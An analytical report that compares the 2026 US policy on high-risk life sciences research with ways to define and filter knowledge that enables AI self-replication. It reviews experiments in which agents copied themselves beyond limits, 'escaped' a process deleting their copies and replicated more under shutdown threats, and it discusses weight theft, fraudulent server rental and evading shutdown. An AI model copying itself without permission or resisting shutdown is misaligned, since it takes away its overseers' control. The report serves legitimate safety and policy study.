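The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it eight days later. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 and the 2017 guidance, and it describes the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It keeps the order's seven outcomes, so in effect the government has kept the second test from 2012 and dropped the first.

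| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society | Prohibited |
| Could potentially have one of those outcomes, and such consequences | Allowed if an independent body finds that it is not in the prohibited group |
| Takes place in a "country of concern", or abroad with an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
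| Takes place in another country with inadequate oversight, and could reasonably pose a threat | Allowed only after the agency assesses the risk |
| Is purely computational, with no country, institution or person of concern | Not prohibited |

The policy has no list of dangerous agents, so it relies on a very broad description. It defines a "biological agent" as any microorganism, or part of one, that can harm a living thing or cause food, water or materials to deteriorate. This includes bread mould. Nobody intends to stop research on bread mould, so other parts of the definition have to exclude it.

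Under the policy, research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it possible but highly unlikely. A project with that potential is reviewed, and one that poses a "substantial risk" is prohibited. The policy does not define "substantial", and experts will sometimes disagree about whether a project has crossed from the first category into the second.

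The second judgement is whether the consequences are significant and negative for society, such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system or serious trade losses for farmers. The drafters added that the harm could include "an information hazard", meaning information that is dangerous because of what people could do with it. The policy can therefore apply to an experiment even if the microbe never leaves the laboratory and only the method gets out.

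Suppose a university team wants to find out how easily the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a new antibiotic. Under the 2014 policy, the team could stop once it saw that the bacterium wasn't on the list. Now it has to recognize that resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, decide whether the risk of it is substantial, and assess how a resistant strain might affect society. Two reviewers could apply the definition correctly and still disagree. One might say that doctors don't use the drug yet, so patients would lose nothing if the bacterium became resistant to it. The other might answer that tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year and that a resistant strain could ruin a drug they need.

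According to a note in the policy, reviewers should weigh the benefits when research contributes to medicines or vaccines, and the policy does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products". This will probably help the tuberculosis team, though it adds another thing to weigh. To get potentially dangerous research approved, the team must submit a risk mitigation plan, but the policy states that this "is not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" dangerous or potentially dangerous research, which is likely to confuse them. The drafters presumably meant that the team must change the experiment until it is no longer dangerous, but then it is hard to see why the policy has a separate category of permitted, potentially dangerous research.

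The outcome definition is vague, but it can cover things that a list cannot. The clearest example is "mirror life", microorganisms that scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Nobody has made one, and some scientists fear that it could threaten nearly everything alive. The government used a footnote to place mirror organisms under the first outcome, but the general wording might have covered them anyway. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

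### Designs on a computer

The government treats computational work differently. A scientist can use federal money to build biological software, or to design a new form of biological agent on a computer, as long as no foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create the agent.

This line is much easier to apply than the seven outcomes because making something in a laboratory is visible and takes materials and equipment. But it leaves the design uncontrolled, even though a design is mostly knowledge. For now, the government strictly regulates biological knowledge that comes from experiments but exempts most of what comes from computers. That exemption may not last, because the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology meets AI.

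That choice is defensible because somebody still has to turn a design into an organism, and the government can intervene at that point. An AI agent's instructions for copying itself need no comparable step, because the computer that holds them can usually carry them out.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

Because the definition leaves so much open, most of the policy's 12 pages are about who decides whether research meets it. Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the proposed work is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The university certifies the statement, and then the funding agency checks it.

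If the answer is "potentially", the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan for removing the danger. These documents then go to a single independent review body for the whole government, whose members will include biologists, doctors, ethicists, and people from law enforcement and national security. It should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work.

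Each year, the review body can also audit up to 25% of the negative answers, which are the statements agencies pass on saying that research is harmless. The drafters set no minimum, so it could audit none.

A scientist who finds that their work may have become dangerous must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from all federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the university's own. Grant contracts must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses when someone obtains its money dishonestly.

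It is reasonable to punish a scientist who lies about an experiment, but the policy also lists failure to "recognize and report" unexpected dangerous research among the reasons for losing funding. That is a severe penalty for misjudging a definition on which experts can disagree. Answering "potentially" means months of paperwork, but answering "no" risks five years without funding, so many scientists in doubt will probably answer "potentially" or choose another subject, as the tuberculosis team might well do.

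The policy also covers some privately funded research. A university that takes federal life sciences money must look for dangerous research in all its laboratories, whoever funds it, and report what it finds to its main federal funding agency every year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for it. The White House expects that stopping this research entirely would require a new law.

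### Where implementation stands

The government gave itself 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish instructions for researchers. Counting from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October and 17 November 2026. Another paragraph of the policy allows 180 days for agencies' guidance, until 16 January 2027, which is also the deadline for universities to have their own committees. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension was to end once both the guidance and the review body were in place.

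In mid-November the flagged projects were still awaiting a decision. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, kept the policy on its "watchlist" and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. By then, some of the tuberculosis projects had been suspended for more than a year without anyone having decided whether they were dangerous. A list would have avoided this delay, because it can take effect the day it is published.

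### Objections from both sides

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the earlier rules as "complex and subjective" and the new policy as "a single, clear standard". The new policy does replace overlapping policies that confused people, but it doesn't seem less subjective, because it uses the words "substantial", "significant" and "non-trivial" instead of a list of 15 named agents.

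Lipsitch, now at Stanford, made the point as a supporter of stricter control who had cautiously backed the May 2025 order. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". An official who wants to approve a risky experiment can call its dangers insubstantial, and the Congressional Research Service warned in 2025 that people could manipulate a definition to let research continue outside a policy.

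Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She points out that scientists often can't predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. This is a serious problem for any rule about outcomes, and the Australian team that worked on the mouse virus, for example, would have truthfully answered "no" on its form.

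The American Society for Microbiology objects more broadly that shutting down work in the policy's categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats" (ASM, 2026). Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

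Segal's alternative, better facilities, would reduce accidents but wouldn't prevent someone else from misusing published methods. Gronvall's suspicion about motives is difficult to test. Her practical worry has better support, since NIH had already suspended antibody studies under nearly the same seven outcomes. Much now depends on whether the review body works quickly and publishes enough of its reasoning for scientists to learn what the definition covers. The policy requires an annual public report on the body's recommendations. If the reports are detailed, past decisions could slowly make the definition more precise, as court rulings do for vague laws. The 2017 process produced no such record because the health department kept its assessments private.

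### What lists and outcomes each cost

The history from 2012 to 2026 does not show that either kind of definition, by agent or by outcome, is better. The 15-agent list was clear and easy to apply, but it left out coronaviruses and anything new. The seven outcomes can cover an organism that doesn't exist yet, but a qualified person has to judge each doubtful project, and scientists can't be sure of the answer beforehand. A longer list, like the one in 2024, covers more but still leaves out unforeseen agents. A narrower outcome, like a pandemic, requires fewer judgements but leaves out tuberculosis, though that omission may be a good thing.

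The American government still uses a list for rules that bind people it doesn't fund. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories, including those of private companies, must register before they can hold any listed agent, and the health department can fine those that break the rules. The 2026 policy leaves these laws in place. The outcome definition, by contrast, is a condition of funding. A funder can judge proposals case by case and turn one down because it seems too risky, but a law that applies to everyone and carries penalties has to tell people fairly exactly what they may not do.

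The international part of the policy also keeps a list, but it names foreign countries, institutions and people instead of microbes. Officials found it easier to agree on which parties they distrusted than on what was dangerous. The same happened with the American export rules for intrusion software, which rely on the Group D countries because they define the software so broadly.

Biology's list worked as well as it did because most biologists never work with pathogens like Ebola. Defining AI replication by its outcome would have its own difficulties, but a list of commands would cover every system administrator's daily work.

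### Why biology can review one case at a time

Case-by-case review is possible in biology because the field was already organised in a way that suits it. In 2023, 8,599 people at 226 organisations were registered with the select agent programme. The United States alone has hundreds of thousands of systems administrators, and many other people set up servers as a small part of their jobs or as a hobby. By dropping its list, the government has moved somewhat closer to having to cover a group that large, because every scientist who applies for federal life sciences money now has to fill in the form.

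Biologists also work in institutions that are used to reviewing their research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which proposes a new biosafety policy, dates the first NIH guidelines for work with altered DNA to nearly 50 years ago. Universities have had committees to apply those guidelines ever since, alongside others that review experiments on patients and animals, so the government could ask universities to add another. A company that runs servers may have a security team, but it has no tradition of asking outside experts before installing software.

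Public money gives these committees their authority. A university that ignores the rules can lose grants for all its life scientists, so its administrators have a strong reason to enforce them. That leverage doesn't extend to organizations that take no public money. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Companies pay for nearly all server work themselves, so a government that wanted similar influence over it would have to pass a law or find some other benefit it could withdraw.

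Pathogens are also physical things that scientists have to obtain, store and contain. In 2020, only 190 organisations with high-containment laboratories and eight with maximum-containment ones were registered with the select agent programme. Even someone who wants to build a virus from a published design has to buy the DNA or a machine that makes it. From July 2027, scientists with NIH funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. These checkpoints work even when the knowledge has spread. The weights of an open AI model can reach another continent in a few minutes, and the nearest thing AI has to a controlled material is the graphics processor, which thousands of businesses rent out by the hour.

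Biology research is also slow. A grant often runs for several years, so a team can tolerate a 90-day review. An engineer may have only a day to move a model, and an agent can copy itself in hours. A committee could approve a company's general procedure for moving its models, but it could not review each copy in time.

Biology's reviewers can also act before the knowledge exists. If they stop an experiment, nobody learns its result, at least until another laboratory tries it. AI companies that filter biology out of training data have a similar advantage, since the most dangerous details are scarce even in the scientific literature. By contrast, the manuals for installing and starting a model are already public.

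## Testing possible definitions of replication-enabling knowledge

Anyone who wants to control the knowledge behind replication has to define replication first and then decide which knowledge is close enough to it to control. The Wassenaar members took the same two steps with intrusion software. They described techniques, whereas the 2026 American biology policy describes outcomes. A regulator or an AI company could define replication in either of these ways, or in three others:

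- by technique: moving a model's weights to another machine and starting an inference server there
- by purpose: using software or instructions "specially designed" for AI systems to replicate
- by outcome: an AI system producing a running copy of itself
- by authorisation: an AI system producing a running copy without permission from the owner of the machine, the account or the model
- by a combination: an AI system producing an unauthorised copy that also resists shutdown

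A useful definition would cover an agent that escapes from its developer but not the insurance company's assistant that moves to a bigger server on request. The table applies all five definitions to six ordinary jobs and to three cases that nearly everyone would want to prevent. In each case, an agent built on an open-weight model does the work, using general-purpose tools except in the security test.

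| Case | Technique | Purpose | Outcome | Authorisation | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a service to a bigger server | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adding copies when demand rises | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Restoring a system from a backup | Yes | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Mirroring public weights on another site | Half | No | No | No | No |
| Starting a sub-agent on the same server | No | Arguable | No | No | No |
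| Testing replication with the owner's agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copying its weights off-site without permission and running them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it resists shutdown |
| Renting servers by fraud and running a copy there | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it resists shutdown |
| Making more copies than a set limit allows | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it resists shutdown |

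An ideal column would have six noes followed by three yeses, and only the authorisation column does. In the fraud case, the cloud company agreed to rent the servers, but it was deceived about the customer, so its permission shouldn't count. The purpose column is nearly the reverse of the ideal, because it includes the security test and none of the real problems.

### Techniques and special designs

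A definition based on technique would cover moving a service, adding copies and restoring a backup, because all three involve getting a model running on another machine. Mirroring public weights would meet only part of the definition, because the mirror site stores the file but doesn't run it. As with spyware, adding technical detail would not separate misuse from an engineer's routine work, because the detail would describe both more exactly.

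A definition by technique also misses replication that moves no weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on tiny models, of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, in which each offspring is trained from scratch. A rule about moving weights would not cover these models, but the simplest of them can only reproduce and are therefore an unlikely threat. The definition also misses agents that spread as text files, which is a more practical gap.

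A replication rule limited to "specially designed" items would be too narrow to cover escaped agents. Air and colleagues gave their agents standard Linux programs and existing harnesses, and the agents installed a widely used inference server. Apart from the targets and the prompt, little in the experiment was made specially for replication. A rule based on purpose would cover the prompt, as well as a script that the insurance company wrote so its assistant could move itself, but an escaping agent could replicate without either.

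Sub-agents are a borderline case under this definition because some harnesses have a feature designed specifically to start more agents. Programmers use it to divide large jobs, which nobody would call an escape.

### What researchers count as a copy

Researchers mostly define replication by its outcome, not by whether the copying was permitted. Pan and colleagues look for a running, separate copy with the same functions, and require only that the system "has access to" the new device, which would include access through a stolen password. A restored backup is harder to classify because it runs without the original, as the definition requires, but the original may no longer exist to do the restoring.

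Zhang and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, use a definition that requires an agent to copy its weights, but some of their own experiments did not meet it. The agents built on Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models copied only the agent software and its settings, and every copy kept calling the model developer's servers. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports one of the same experiments, adds that the laboratory ran the DeepSeek models through the vendor's servers. In total, eight of the 21 model variants did not copy their weights.

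Zhang and colleagues argue that twenty copies calling a remote model pose much the same risk as twenty local copies, because they still use up network capacity, give administrators more to monitor and may escape oversight. They wanted to measure whether an agent might overwhelm a cluster of machines, whereas Pan and colleagues, who mostly excluded remote models, asked whether copies could survive without the original. A legal definition would have to address one of these concerns or both.

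AI companies haven't agreed on a definition that a regulator could adopt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers updated their safety frameworks in 2025, adding sections on autonomous replication and other subjects. But the frameworks still differ in how they define risk levels and the thresholds between them.

### Copying under load

Definitions based on outcome are hardest to apply to copies that an agent makes to cope with demand, as in the load test by Zhang and colleagues. Many companies use an automatic scaler for this, a program that adds copies when demand passes a threshold and removes them when it falls. The researchers accept that replication is "a legitimate solution" here, provided the agent keeps it under control.

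The task called for three running instances, but 14 of the 21 agent variants went over that number at least once in ten trials, and seven went over it in at least half of their trials. GPT-4o went over it only once, yet it made 38 copies in all. If it made the two additional copies that the task required in each of the other nine trials, it made 20 in that one.

People who set up an automatic scaler normally give it a maximum. The agents' task instructions set no maximum, and the agents were told only to take "appropriate measures" when the service became overloaded. Making 20 copies was wasteful, but it's hard to say that the agent lacked permission.

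The results are harder to interpret in the variant where the researchers forbade agents to consume or interfere with cluster resources. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes this as a test of "unauthorized" replication. OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in nine of ten trials without the rule. With the rule, it replicated in two and often kept checking the load without acting. When the researchers also threatened to shut the agent down and replace it if it failed, it replicated in three. Zhang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that agents may disregard constraints when their survival is at stake, but one additional trial is very weak evidence for that.

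Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying itself under this rule, but the July 2025 edition calls its behaviour conservative and its risk minimal because it never made more copies than the task required. The same behaviour would rate as badly as possible on authorisation and as well as possible on the amount of copying.

Neither verdict is quite fair. The agent still had to restore the service to a healthy state, and any running program uses some of the cluster's resources, so even doing nothing would have broken the new rule if read literally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies under the rule, and it failed its task every time.

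### When escape is the right answer

In a second experiment, the laboratory ran an automatic process that kept removing copies of the agent's service to free up resources, while the agent had to keep the service available. Starting more copies in the same place worked only briefly, because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to create a separate group of copies that the process wasn't removing. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* calls this an "escape" and counts it as completing the task.

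The table gives the number of trials out of ten for some of the models in both experiments.

| Model | Load: made a copy | Load: made too many | Removal: made a copy | Removal: escaped | Removal: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70b | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
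| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 |

The two Claude models never made too many copies under load but usually did when a process was removing their copies, while Qwen-2.5-72b did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change in the Claude models to survival pressure, but at least one recorded run has a more ordinary explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already created a working new group when it checked the old one, saw that it was still shrinking, and apparently concluded that its solution had failed. It then created another group, as a human administrator might.

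Only seven of the 21 variants escaped, and it's difficult to say whether they had permission. In the scenario, whoever ran the cluster had set up a process to remove copies and presumably wanted fewer of them, but the agent's instructions required the service to stay available. In one successful run, the agent asked for 11 copies of the existing service, saw that this did not solve the problem, and then used the standard command for creating a new service. Someone with the agent's instructions and a complete record of its commands still could not tell whether it was doing its job or defying the cluster's owner. Zhang's group writes that escape is "neither ignored nor endorsed as safe", which is sensible for an experiment but would not help a court decide whether the agent had permission.

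### Agents that spread without weights

Small text files define an OpenClaw agent, and one of them, called SOUL, contains its core instructions. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a 48-hour experiment in which OpenClaw agents used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and some rewrote their own SOUL files.

The researchers then took the file that an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten and gave it to agents running on other models. They tested each agent on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions, before and after receiving the file. The number of pages that fooled the agent fell from 16 to 10 on Qwen3-32B and from seven to four on DeepSeek-V3.2. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a text file can carry some of an agent's behaviour from one company's model to another's.

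*Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that an agent that copies its weights file replicates but does not evolve, because the copy is perfect. Agents that rewrite their text files before copying them can evolve, since some of the changes might make the copies better at spreading.

A definition based on weights does not cover these agents. A definition based on authorisation can, as long as its drafters refer to "a running copy of the agent" rather than to weights. But making such a copy requires only knowing how to copy a text file and start a program, and nobody could remove that knowledge from a model and still sell the model for computer work.

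### Where authorisation gives the wrong answer

The problem in the last three cases of the table is a lack of permission, which partly explains why authorisation did best. It does less well on other cases.

Suppose someone releases an agent that earns its own money, rents servers from companies that accept cryptocurrency without asking for identification, and pays every bill. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that such agents are a near-term possibility. The agent can last only if its expected income at least covers its costs and, once it has begun to copy itself, it starts new copies faster than people take the old ones down.

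One cited report describes an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Renting hardware for a small Qwen3.6 model at $1 an hour costs $168 a week, so an agent with that income could just about afford to run one copy, if it had few other expenses and people kept reading the blog.

A definition based on authorisation does not cover an agent that replicates with the permission of everyone who needs to give it. In this case, the cloud companies agreed to rent out the machines, the model's licence lets anyone run it, and the person who released the agent wanted it to spread. Yet eventually nobody, including that person, may be able to switch it off, which is the outcome that first made people worry about replication.

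The definition also covers some harmless copying. An employee might ask the company's AI assistant to set up a copy of itself on a spare server and forget to tell the IT department. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that most organisations already contain AI agents they never approved. Copies like these break office rules, but few people would class them with an escaped AI.

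Adding resistance to shutdown, as the combined definition does, would exclude the employee's copy. It would also exclude a fraudulently rented copy until someone tried to turn it off, and by then there might be hundreds of copies. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* instead proposes a "red line" at unauthorised replication that also causes widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure. This describes a disaster reasonably well, but a rule meant to prevent one has to apply before the disruption occurs.

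Qu and colleagues define a "self-sovereign agent" without reference to permission. Such an agent works without human oversight, pays its own expenses, adapts when conditions change, and can move or copy itself so that no single person or company can easily shut it down. They call its copying "reproduction" rather than "mere scaling" because each new copy can earn money and make further copies independently. The insurance company's additional copies have the same software but no money of their own, and the company can turn them all off.

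This definition probably best identifies the copies worth worrying about. It covers the agent that pays its bills and excludes automatic scaling. But whether a copy meets it depends on who controls the money and the machines, which nobody can learn from the instructions the agent followed.

### Reading permission off a text

These faults might be tolerable in a rule about acts, because courts often have to decide whether someone had permission and can hear witnesses. But a rule about knowledge has to classify texts, or what a model has learned from them, before anyone has acted.

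Suppose the insurance company's engineer writes a two-page runbook for moving the assistant. An agent could follow it to carry out a requested move, restore a backup, or set up a copy on a fraudulently rented server. If a manager approves a move and later cancels it, an agent that carries on is making an unauthorised copy, even though the runbook hasn't changed. Nobody could have predicted this from reading the runbook beforehand.

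Some texts have an obvious purpose, such as a guide to stealing a developer's weights without setting off its alarms. An AI company could sensibly keep such a guide out of a model, but the guide would add only knowledge of theft and concealment. To install and start the model afterwards, a thief would need the same instructions as an engineer.

Having computers record permission is another possible answer, but what a system lets an agent do shows little about what the owner wanted. In one recorded run of the load test, the agent made its copies using only its default privileges. Air and colleagues ran their open-weight agents in a mode that skips the usual request for approval before each command, so the harness would let an agent run a command whether or not anyone had agreed to it.

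Blycha and colleagues make the same distinction in legal terms. Existing technical standards can show that a system authorised an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They propose an independent registry that would tie each agent to an identifiable person or organisation, and they count an agent's copy of itself as an agent too.

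A registry like this, or a written limit on the number of copies, would make permission much easier to check, because someone could compare the number of running copies with the limit, as an automatic scaler does. The check would still apply to a particular copy at a particular time, as the 2017 export exemption for software updates depends on the owner's authorisation when the update runs. The check would not help anyone decide which manuals a model may learn from.

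### A narrower remainder

A supporter of control could accept all of this and reply that the ordinary parts don't need to be controlled. An escaped agent also has to get machines and keep them, which may take knowledge that honest administrators seldom use, such as how to pass identity checks by deceit or evade a shutdown. A definition limited to such knowledge would not cover the insurance company.

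Knowledge of how to deceive identity checks is the most promising candidate. A reader can recognise a guide to opening accounts under a false name without knowing who will use it, because the deceit is part of the content. Banks' fraud teams need some of this knowledge, but they are a much smaller group than server administrators, and a company could make exceptions for them.

An agent may not need to deceive anyone to get a server. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, whether or not they are an identifiable person, and that some services already sell access to models or computing power for cryptocurrency. An agent could also use an account that its owner has already opened. Removing the knowledge of identity fraud would therefore close only some of the routes to a server.

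Evading shutdown is harder to define. Much of an administrator's work is keeping a service running when machines disappear, and a standard command was enough to escape in the laboratory's removal experiment. Any service that promptly replaces failed servers meets Qu's condition of starting copies faster than they go down. Replacing servers becomes evasion only when someone with the authority to stop the service is trying to stop it. Pan and colleagues were concerned that systems trying to replicate ended conflicting programs and searched the machine for useful information, but administrators do both to get an installation working.

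The more distinctive parts of evasion are hiding programs from a machine's owner and disabling the tools that would find them. Malware writers need these skills too, and a definition of malicious hacking would probably cover most of them already. The same is true of breaking into machines. Some of the knowledge that enables replication is therefore distinct from ordinary systems administration, but most of that is knowledge of fraud and hacking.

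The experiments suggest that a rule limited to this remainder might achieve little. Except in the tests by Air and colleagues, the agents already had login details or permission to run commands on the machines they used, so a model that knew nothing about fraud, break-ins or concealment could have succeeded.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the supporter of control, because most of these experiments provided the machines and ended soon after the copy started working. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find machines and keep them while people looked for it. The narrower knowledge might matter much more for that. If so, removing that knowledge could make a rogue agent easier to catch, even though the agent would still know how to copy itself.

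## Filtering the knowledge out of AI models

To keep some knowledge of replication out of a model, an AI company could filter the training data, use unlearning on the finished model, or make the knowledge collect in parts of the model that the company can delete. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on biology, where they work well enough to make it reasonable to ask whether they would work on server administration.

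### How filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

The researchers first chose which knowledge to filter out. Real weapons instructions would have been dangerous to work with, so they chose related biology that is fairly harmless but that a weapon maker would probably know. A public multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, already covered this biology and came with 24,453 documents on the same subjects. The researchers had a language model read these documents and list their characteristic terms, such as "pathogen".

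The researchers next checked more than 400 million training documents for about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog summary of the study. A program flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, a crude method that takes very little compute. In one version, the researchers passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored the harmless ones. Even with this step, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

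The list of terms flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The researchers removed these and used more of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same amount. The removed documents included a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

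Finally, the researchers measured what the filtered models had lost. They first had to tighten WMDP-Bio, the test of the targeted knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right. On the strictest version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The loss also lasted through further training. Anyone who has an open model's weights can train it on the missing subject, so the researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

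But filtering did not stop a model from using facts in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. Every defence the researchers tried failed, though, when they both retrained the model and gave it the text.

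Anthropic published a similar study in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained a medium-sized model without them. It scored 30.8% on harmful questions, compared with 33.7% without filtering. Random guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss in code, prose or general knowledge. Because the unfiltered score was already close to chance, this is weaker evidence than O'Brien's. The study also shows how hard it is to specify what a filter should remove. A larger model did best at sorting the researchers' made-up examples, but when they added it as a second check on real documents, the filter stopped working.

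Filtering can be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases about medicine and tried to keep the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on medical exams and lost only a little of its knowledge of biology. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents reduced this ability far less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

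The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the smallest model in Palisade's replication experiments is 15 times larger than this one. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful the model finds with a search tool.

### Removing knowledge after training

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from models they already have. A common unlearning method, RMU, adjusts a model until text on the chosen subject produces meaningless internal signals while other text produces the same signals as before. But the removed knowledge tends to come back. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used RMU to remove biology knowledge from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models Palisade tested.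 They then trained the model further on 250 million tokens of ordinary data that contained no life sciences material, and most of the biology knowledge returned.

Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, relies on the model's many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. They add new experts and train the model so that hazardous text changes only the new ones and general text changes only the old ones. Then they delete the new experts and clean up the rest with a light round of RMU. The table shows the percentage of WMDP's biology and hacking questions the model answered correctly before and after the further training.

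| Version of the model | Biology, before | Biology, after | Hacking, before | Hacking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| REX | 32.4 | 42.8 | 28.2 | 27.3 |

A developer can keep the complete version for customers it trusts and release the version without the extra experts. Removing the hacking knowledge slightly lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge, from 82.2% to 81.3% after further training.

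Similar methods work during the original training. Shilov and colleagues confined biology to a removable part of a 254-million-parameter model. This slowed the model's general learning by 6%. After that part was removed, restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as after strict filtering. After RMU, it took only 13 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave their models a removable module for each of several subjects. When half of the training texts had no subject label, ordinary filtering missed a lot of the material it was supposed to remove. The modular models learned from that material too, but much of what they learned seems to have collected in the removable modules. This would help with server administration, because nobody could label all the text that teaches it.

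### Why servers are a harder target than viruses

Dangerous biology appears mostly in specialist papers, while programmers paste installation commands into forum questions, blog posts and bug reports. A list of forbidden terms for biology can include "pathogen", but one for replication would need words like "install", "copy" and "server", which would flag a large share of everything written about computers. Removing most of those documents might still not be enough. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

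Filtering out server administration would also damage more commercially valuable skills than filtering out biology. When Jin and colleagues removed biology from three models, 57 to 75% of the loss in general knowledge fell on ten biology and health subjects, which made up only 15% of the questions. Companies can still easily sell a chatbot that is slightly worse at anatomy, but the subject closest to server administration is software engineering, the work they most want agents to do.

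People who collect texts about computer security don't separate system administration from hacking. *RedSage* (2026) describes training a cybersecurity model on a collection that includes Linux manuals and command-line cheat sheets as well as hacking tutorials. *AGT^AO* (2026) gives an example from an unlearning test in which the "dangerous knowledge" is that a Windows password longer than 15 characters prevents the computer from creating an LM hash, an old and easily cracked record of the password. A model gets the best mark for politely refusing to explain this, even though an administrator who wants to protect passwords needs to know it.

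O'Brien's filtered models could still use any facts included in their input. In biology, somebody would still have to find the right paper and do the laboratory work. For server work, an agent can open the manual itself, and many programs print their own instructions on request. A developer could hardly stop an agent from reading manuals, because it has to read what the computer displays to do any work at all.

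In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought that search tools made little difference to the danger, because a person could look up the same facts without a model. O'Brien (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong that this reasoning applied to the era of chatbots, and that agents now give enormous help even to someone who already knows how to code. The 2025 argument is even weaker for replication, because the agent looks things up for itself.

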